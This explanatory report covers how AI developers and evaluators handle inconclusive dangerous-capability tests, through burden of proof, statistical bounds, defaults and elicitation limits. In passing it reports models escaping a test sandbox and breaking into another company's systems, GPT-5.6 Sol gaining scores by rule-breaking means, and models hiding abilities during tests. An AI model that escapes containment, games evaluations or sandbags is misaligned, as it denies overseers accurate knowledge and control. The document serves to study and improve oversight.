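# Burden of proof and default decisions when dangerous-capability evaluations are inconclusive

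## What the evaluations decide and what "inconclusive" means

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release and often during training. Government institutes and independent organisations also test some of these models. The dangers listed most often in developers' policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back.

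Evaluation results are often inconclusive. For example, a model may answer hard questions about laboratory work, but nobody knows whether its help would enable a beginner to do that work. The developer still has to decide what to do with the model, and not releasing it is also a decision. Who should have to prove what about such a model, and with how much certainty? What should happen to the model until the question is resolved?

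### From a test to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm. They design proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to perform them. Success triggers an action, such as withholding release until someone has dealt with the risk.

Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which at first exploited 5 percent of the memory flaws of one common type in a benchmark. After other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt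 and all of them when it had several attempts. An evaluation can therefore prove that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators have not found the right approach.

Two biology studies had different results. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with only the internet. In the other study, 153 people did practical laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task.

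In cybersecurity, tests can be much more realistic because the whole activity takes place on computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that models score too high on it for the scores to be useful in comparing them, and Astra may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. It also had experts test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, where the model found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks.

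For automated AI research, evaluators can measure how much a model speeds up the people who build models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimated in autumn 2026 that AI was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The blogger thezvi cites this estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* to dispute Anthropic's judgement that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. The estimate concerned a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close.

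These numbers lead to a decision only when they are compared with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as filters on its answers, restricted access and protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards is called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as "conditional, or if-then, commitments", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, stricter safeguards must follow.

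Anthropic published the earliest of these policies in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. The details vary considerably, but a typical policy specifies a threat, a threshold, a test for that threshold, and a required response.

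The thresholds are mostly stated in words and describe events in the world. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its lower biology threshold at systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. Its threshold for AI research is met if models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic distinguishes this doubling from a doubling of researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not yield twice the progress. An estimate like METR's therefore needs interpretation before it can be compared with the threshold, even where the figures look close.

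A threshold also needs a baseline for judging how much a model helps, usually what people could already do. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to existing risk, including the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI's biology threshold, as METR quotes it, compares a model's assistance with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline included today's rival models, the same laboratory result would show less added help, and a model above the threshold could fall below it without any change in its abilities.

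### Three verdicts, four outcomes

An evaluation can show with stated confidence either that a model has reached the threshold, which rules the capability in, or that it has not, which rules the capability out. If the evidence does neither, the result is inconclusive.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only the goal. OpenAI had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level down, at High. On 1 September, after the further tests described above, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

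A model can receive different verdicts for different dangers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company was "treating" that family of models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, while none of them reached High in AI self-improvement. The word "treating" describes what the developer does and leaves room for doubt about what the models can do.

Evaluations can remain inconclusive for some time. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them.

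The distinction between "ruled out" and "inconclusive" depends partly on the assessor's judgement. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed its lower biology threshold but not the higher one, which concerns new weapons and the replacement of rare experts. Anthropic (2026) had written in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached the threshold then in force for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Another assessor with the same evidence might have called either result inconclusive.

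The developer acts whatever the verdict is, and whether that action is right depends on what the model can actually do. In the table, "dangerous" means the model has reached the threshold in question.

| | Developer treats the model as not dangerous | Developer treats the model as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is dangerous** | False negative: the model goes out without the safeguards it needs | Correct caution: the safeguards answer a real danger |
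| **Model is not dangerous** | Correct release: users get the model without needless limits | False positive: limits or delay fall on a model that did not need them |

Here a "positive" finding is always a finding of danger. Writers on drug approval often use "false positive" and "false negative" the other way round, because their positive finding is that a drug works, which makes approving a bad drug a false positive.

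When results are inconclusive, the developer does not know which row of the table it is in but must still choose a column. OpenAI chose the right-hand column when it tightened its controls on Astra on 7 August, three and a half weeks before it knew which row it was in.

### Burden, standard and default

Arguments about what to do when an evaluation is inconclusive tend to conflate three questions. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and to persuade, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The default decision is what happens to the model when the evidence is inconclusive: release, release with added safeguards, delay or halt.

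Suppose, hypothetically, that everyone agrees the evidence leaves an 80 percent chance that a new model is below the biology threshold. The rule lets the developer release the model without biology filters only if it can show a 95 percent chance; otherwise, the model is released with filters. The filters therefore stay on, even though everyone agrees that the model is probably below the threshold.

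If the standard drops to 75 percent and nothing else changes, the developer can release the model without filters. If the standard stays at 95 percent but the default changes from filtered release to delay, the developer must hold the model back. If only the burden of proof moves, with filtered release still the default, an outside evaluator who wants the model held back must show a 95 percent chance that it lies above the threshold. The evidence supports only a 20 percent chance, so the evaluator fails and the developer releases the model with filters. The outcome is the same as in the original case, but the developer did not have to prove anything.

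The burden of proof and the default decision can be set separately in this way only if there is an option between release and no release. With only those two choices, setting one also sets the other. For example, if a model is withheld unless the developer proves it safe, the developer bears the burden of proof. This is probably why the two are so often confused.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that automated monitors watch the company's training runs and page staff when a model appears to have broken through a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alarm is false. This internal rule places the burden of proof on those who would continue, requires conclusive proof, and makes a pause the default.

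Frameworks are seldom so explicit about whole models, and they differ on who has to prove what. A developer can argue that its model lacks a capability, or accept that the model has it and argue that safeguards contain it. Either argument can support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. Amazon's framework, in the passage METR reproduces, provides for safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, this requires no additional safeguards when the results are inconclusive. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer with a model past Anthropic's biology thresholds make a "strong argument" that neither its products nor any theft of its weights will make catastrophe significantly more likely. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and halt development whenever the developer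 cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests.

### Four decisions about one model

The term "release" is also too coarse. A developer decides whether to keep training a model, whether to use it internally, whether to offer it through a service the company controls, and whether to publish its weights. The same inconclusive result can affect each of these decisions differently.

Training comes up first because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, although Astra was not involved, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate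 safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

Company staff typically use models with fewer restrictions than customers do. The threshold for automated AI research matters most during this internal use, because a model that speeds up research does so even if it is never released. Anthropic likewise expects sabotage by a misaligned model to become a danger first inside major AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence about their safety. After its August finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but allowed work that met them to continue.

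A controlled service keeps the weights on the developer's own machines and lets users send requests. The developer can filter those requests, vet users, and revise its decisions later. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55 percent fewer requests than the version before it, and that organisations could apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release on 3 September with strengthened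 protections, and OpenAI had already said that the most advanced cybersecurity functions would go to a small group of testers first.

Publishing the weights gives up those controls. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, remove its safety training or train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Publication also makes the earlier tests weaker evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can hope to find a model's dangerous uses before attackers do only if they have some advantage, such as versions without safety training or the ability to train the model for the dangerous task. Once the weights are public, evaluators lose most of that advantage, and attackers can keep trying new elicitation methods long after the evaluators have finished.

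## What it proves when a test finds nothing: the statistics

A single success is enough to show that a model can do something. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the seven failures do not weaken the finding that it can do so.

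Suppose the institute had stopped after three attempts. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, chance of failing all three, in which case the evaluators would have seen only failures from a model that had the ability. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) described showing that a model will not be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions as "a really hard claim to support". Failures can only put an upper limit on the model's estimated success rate, and more failed attempts make that limit lower.

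### How many failures rule out a rate

Let p be the model's success rate per attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate with 95 percent confidence, evaluators ask how high p could be before such a run of failures became less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

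The test is one-sided because the evaluators only want to know whether the rate lies below a limit. The bound is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, whose title begins "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

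| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 new attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

Ruling out a success rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials. The right-hand column matters for misuse because attackers can also try repeatedly. After 100 failures, evaluators cannot exclude a success rate that would give an attacker a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts. A rate of 1 percent may therefore be far too high if attackers can easily make many attempts and need only one success. How low the rate needs to be also depends on how much harm a success would do.

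No model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated attack, before May 2026. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. This doesn't show that the earlier version had the ability, since the model had changed. But ten failures by the earlier version would have been consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent, not far below the newer version's 30 percent.

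### Power, early stopping and many capabilities

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this reasoning to published evaluations. Evaluators name a success rate that would be too high, run independent trials, and count the successes. They may claim that the capability is absent only if so few successes would be improbable if the true rate were that high. The paper found that several widely cited reports of negative results were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims made alongside them.

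The power of such a test is the probability that it rules the capability out when the model's true rate is below the limit. At 95 percent confidence, a test of 100 attempts cannot rule out a rate of 1 percent, because even if every attempt fails, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent. A test of 299 attempts can rule it out, but only if the model never succeeds. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit, would fail all 299 attempts only 74 percent of the time. If the evaluators instead run 473 attempts and allow one success, the confidence stays at 95 percent and the power rises to 92 percent. The larger test therefore gives fewer inconclusive results for models that are below the limit.

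Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. Kaur examined eight public test suites, most of which measure how often a model gives harmful answers. The suites had between a 15 and 59 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. But seven of the eight suites had at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1 percent rate if no prompt produced a harmful answer.

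Evaluators can use fewer trials if they check results as they arrive, provided they fix the stopping rule in advance. The standard method is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, and *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives its formulas for trials that either succeed or fail. Suppose evaluators want to distinguish a success rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. After each trial, they divide the probability of the outcome at the 0.1 percent rate by its probability at the 1 percent rate, and add the natural logarithm of the result to a running score. A failure adds about 0.009, and a success subtracts about 2.3. If the score reaches 2.94, they rule out the 1 percent rate. If it falls to −2.94, they stop claiming that the capability is absent.

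In the sequential test, a model that never succeeds passes after 326 attempts. One success offsets about 254 failures, and two successes within the first 180 attempts end the test. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 628 attempts, while the sequential test needs about 390 on average if the true success rate is 0.1 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi say sequential testing takes up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

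Developers usually test for many dangerous capabilities at once, which gives them more chances to be wrong. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten capabilities, and each test independently has a 5 percent chance of missing this, the chance of at least one false negative is about 40 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, each test may miss only 0.5 percent of the time, so ruling out a 1 percent success rate takes 528 failures instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a Simes correction, which is less strict. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) accepts that other corrections have more power but defends Bonferroni because it works with sample-size planning and sequential monitoring without extra assumptions.

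Some evaluation procedures outside frontier AI include an explicit inconclusive verdict. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing healthcare AI before deployment, rates each of eight criteria as pass, fail or "inconclusive", using a variant of the Bonferroni correction across the eight. A criterion is inconclusive whenever its confidence interval includes the threshold. *RISED* also recommends choosing the test set size separately for each measure, because smaller differences from the threshold take more data to resolve.

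### What a null result should do to a belief

A 95 percent confidence level describes how often the test would go wrong if the model were at the limit, not how likely the model is to be safe. Calculating the probability that this particular model has the capability also requires a prior, which is the probability assigned before the test, and Bayes' rule to update it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, so the prior is 10 percent. The test has a sensitivity of 80 percent, meaning it catches 80 of the 100 dangerous models and misses 20, and it never raises a false alarm. The other 900 models also produce null results, so 20 of the 920 models with null results are dangerous, or about 2.2 percent. If the sensitivity rises to 95 percent, 5 of 905 are dangerous, or about 0.6 percent.

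The prior matters as much as the test. If half the models had the capability, a null result from a test with 80 percent sensitivity would leave a 17 percent chance that the model has it. This fits AISI's advice on safety cases that argue a model is too weak to be dangerous: confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. A model that narrowly fails the hardest tasks has a higher prior than one that also fails the easy tasks, so the same null result is less reassuring.

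Kaur expresses the strength of a null result as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the risk is high divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. For a test with 80 percent sensitivity and no false alarms, the ratio is 0.2, so a null result divides the odds of danger by five. A large test can provide much weaker evidence. Kaur takes 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public suite AdvBench, and compares a harm rate of 0.1 percent with an acceptable rate of 0.05 percent. A run with no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower a 10 percent prior only to about 8 percent.

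Skilled testers can get more evidence from far fewer trials. Kaur considers a hypothetical campaign in which experts adapt their approach as they go and succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 percent would need about 4,400 trials to match that. But if the experts also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough, because the procedure also has to distinguish them from acceptable ones.

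These calculations all depend on the test's sensitivity, which evaluators rarely know. To measure it, they need to run the test repeatedly on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and count how often the test detects it. Kaur found that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate. If the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rate measured on the reference model is too high for the new one. For an ability that no earlier model had, there may be no suitable reference model.

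Uncertainty about a test's sensitivity also limits the value of repeating it. Suppose the evaluators think it equally likely that their method catches 95 percent of dangerous models or only 20 percent. If they start with a 10 percent probability that the model is dangerous, a null result lowers it to 4.5 percent. A second null result with the same method lowers it only to about 3.4 percent, because a poor method would also tend to produce repeated null results, and more trials cannot make up for poor elicitation.

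### How testing affects the delay before detection

Sensitivity also varies with the level of danger, since evaluators may have good tests for modest abilities but few for severe ones. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the testing of successive, increasingly capable AI systems. It places danger on a single scale and assigns each level a detection rate, which represents how well the tests cover that level. In the model, the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can lag behind the true level but never exceed it.

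In this model, the probability of missing a threshold crossing is e^(−A), where A is the detection rate summed over the levels between the threshold and the system's true level. With a constant rate of 0.5 and a system five levels past the threshold, A is 2.5 and the probability of a miss is about 8 percent. A system that has just crossed the threshold is much harder to detect, because few of the tests above the threshold apply to it.

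Bova and colleagues compare two testing programmes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. They score danger from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. If danger rises by one level per time step, the stronger programme detects the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and the weaker one after 1.5. The weaker programme misses the crossing altogether slightly less than 10 percent of the time.

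In the next version of the model, evaluators have few tests above level 6, so the detection rate drops sharply there. The stronger programme still misses only about 10 percent of crossings, but the weaker one misses 40 percent. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing drops off, both programmes miss more than 80 percent. Good coverage below the threshold does not reduce these misses, so evaluators need tests for abilities at and beyond the threshold to detect a crossing. But moving all the effort there is also a mistake in the model, because evaluators then lose track of the danger as it approaches.

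These numbers are illustrations from a simple model, which excludes false alarms and assumes that danger can be ranked on one scale. A time step is an amount of AI progress rather than a number of weeks, so the same lag takes less calendar time when progress speeds up. The lag would grow further where evaluators test only occasionally, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that in practice nobody can run evaluations constantly.

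### When more trials add little evidence

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, and many evaluations break that assumption. Suppose evaluators give a model 10 tasks, run each one 30 times, and see only failures. If the 300 trials were independent, they would be just enough to rule out a 1 percent success rate. But if the model fails a given task for the same reason every time, the repeats add no evidence about other tasks. Evaluators then have only 10 failures as evidence about the wider class of tasks, and the bound rises to 26 percent. Repeated runs, like AISI's ten attempts, can show only how reliably a model performs the task being repeated.

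Most cases lie between full independence and pure repetition. Statisticians divide the number of trials by a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 30 runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones and the bound rises from 1 to nearly 4 percent. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 19, and the bound is 14 percent. Kaur cautions that using the reduced number in the formula is only a first approximation, but correlation clearly raises the bound. The same correction applies to prompts written from a shared template. A hundred probes by one expert who adapts each to the last answer count as a single trial.

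As an example, Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model, which stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. From these figures, one can estimate that between 0.3 and 3.1 percent of prompts would produce such a response, but not what share of responses are harmful, which is what matters to users. In nine developers' reports, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

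Barnett and Thiergart note that even perfectly independent trials support predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set. They also state the further assumption needed to extend a null result to a real attack, which is that success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. If there is another route to the same harm, a model may fail every proxy and still be dangerous. The assumption may be defensible for human misuse, where experts can work out the routes attackers would take. It is much harder to defend for a model acting on its own, which might find a route no person would think of.

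Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* proves a version of this for AI agents. If some situations arise in use but never in testing, a safe agent and an unsafe one can produce identical test records. If the dangerous situations are merely rare in testing, the number of test runs needed is inversely proportional to their frequency. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* shows that evaluators can certify performance across several environments from a limited sample when the environments overlap enough, but that testing from the outside cannot in general certify that a rule holds in every possible case.

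One partial remedy is importance sampling, which is used in testing physical machines. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how engineers deliberately test the conditions where failures are most likely, then weight each result by how often that condition occurs in normal operation. This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to estimate a rare failure rate. Results are hard to weight this way for language models. Kaur observes that nobody has published a large collection of real attacks on deployed models, so evaluators have little basis for estimating how common each kind of attack is.

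### What behavioural tests can establish

Kaur argues against dismissing tests that measure only a model's behaviour. When a test of practical size finds nothing, that is strong evidence if the harm is fairly common, but not if it is very rare. Kaur calculates that with at most 100,000 trials, a null result cannot even halve the odds of danger if the harm rate that counts as dangerous is below about 0.0014 percent and the acceptable rate is half of that. It is unknown whether help with biological or chemical weapons falls in that range. If it does, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the test and rely on other evidence.

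This conclusion assumes that the model does not deliberately hide what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) examines that assumption mathematically, starting from the distinctions that a model and its evaluator can each draw. An evaluator who can tell two inputs apart will notice if the model cannot, because the model has to answer both in the same way. But if the model draws finer distinctions than the evaluator does, it can ignore them and answer as a weaker model would. If the imitation is exact, no evaluator can detect it from behaviour alone. In the Bayesian calculation, such a model reduces the test's sensitivity to zero, so a prior of 10 percent stays at 10 percent after any number of trials.

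Exact imitation is an extreme case, and a real model might make mistakes that a better evaluator would catch. Mahran suggests combining evaluators who notice different things, since together they may make distinctions that none could make alone. But a developer who uses only a model's behaviour to argue that it lacks an ability still has to assume that it cooperated with the test.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that what behavioural tests can establish depends on the type of claim. They consider these tests sufficient to show that a capability is present, and often adequate to show robustness to specified attacks or narrow limits on capability. They consider them insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive, because a model that conceals such a property during testing produces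 the same results as one without it. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion, though such a claim may still be true.

Seth and Sankarapu also say that behavioural tests cannot support claims about limits on catastrophic capability. That seems too broad as a general rule. A null result can be strong evidence that a capability is absent if the evaluation has a good positive control and the success rate that matters is not tiny. Their argument is more convincing when the model might be hiding the capability, because the claim that it lacks the capability then depends on its having no hidden objective.

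Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Independent evaluators usually lack the access needed to run probes, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a probe can give reproducible results without identifying the mechanism that matters. They would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone, or if trials showed that internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at separating aligned from misaligned models.

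## Why more testing often fails to settle the question

Running a test more times reduces chance error, but not error that affects every run in the same way. Such an error can make the model look less able than it is (a low bias), which leads to false negatives, or more able than it is (a high bias), which leads to false positives. If a model passes a test with a low bias, it almost certainly has the capability, and if it fails a test with a high bias, it probably lacks the capability. A failure on a test with a low bias, or a pass on one with a high bias, is much weaker evidence.

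### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, therefore treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on the model's capability. Repeating the test with the same set-up only measures that lower bound more precisely. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, cites work by METR on certain multistep tasks, where changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version.

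Results may also be biased low because evaluators get a weaker model than users do. METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and AISI's original results for it came from an early version. In a forum comment, Alexander Barry wrote that this version seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026.

### Tasks that stand in poorly for the harm

Proxy tasks can mislead in either direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the organisation's best-known measurement, the "50 percent time horizon". METR gives models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to do most of them to find out how long each one takes. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore means the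 model has even odds on a task that takes a person two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

These tasks are tidier than real work because each comes with full instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their results were scored as a whole. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists further differences that METR had acknowledged, such as the lack of other agents to cooperate or compete with, and argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. For a capability threshold, this objection matters mainly when a model passes the test. A model that fails tidy tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones, so a failure can still help to rule a capability out.

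The human times are uncertain too. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Running the models more often cannot correct errors in the human data.

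Equal ratios between time horizons don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one, but that difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who projects when a horizon will reach a threshold has to allow for this difference.

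A gap between tests and reality means a dangerous capability could go undetected, but it is not evidence that one exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about the evaluation weaknesses that the International AI Safety Report describes.

### Models that outrun the test

Once a test is saturated, its scores stop rising even if models continue to improve, so the results understate what the models can do. METR ran into this problem with Mythos Preview in May 2026. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours (95 percent interval: 8.5 to 55 hours), but only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It had enlarged the set as recently as January, raising the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

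Five tasks of a given length are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If the model solves four, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate on tasks of that length runs from 28 to 99 percent. METR runs each task six times, but the repeats add little because models are fairly consistent on any one task. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

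Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks only at a success rate of 50 percent, and that plenty of room remains at 80 or 95 percent. This is a fair point about whether a model can replace an engineer, whose work has to be reliable. It is less relevant to misuse, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only a low success rate. High reliability is also difficult to measure. METR says that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

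Companies could say that the biological risk was low while models did worse than experts on written tests, but saturation has removed that argument. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a co-author of the wet-lab trial described below, writing for METR (2026). The loss of that argument put Anthropic's models in the zone of ambiguity.

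Evaluators can write harder tests, as METR did in November 2026. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Such tasks let evaluators measure stronger models again, but people have to judge the answers, which is slower than automatic scoring and leaves more to dispute. Developers face the same difficulty when they replace saturated tests with opinion, as Anthropic partly did when it surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6.

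### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs that broke the rules

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its general release. In some runs, the model improved its score by means the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested using the same software. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs.

| How METR counted the rule-breaking runs | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
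|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the tasks' reliable range |

Counting the runs as failures biases the estimate low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes biases it high, because the model did not do the work the tasks were designed to measure. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

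METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Running the same tasks again would have produced more disputed runs. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model breaks the rules, so clearer instructions might have helped. But evaluators would then have needed to retest earlier models the same way before comparing them with Sol.

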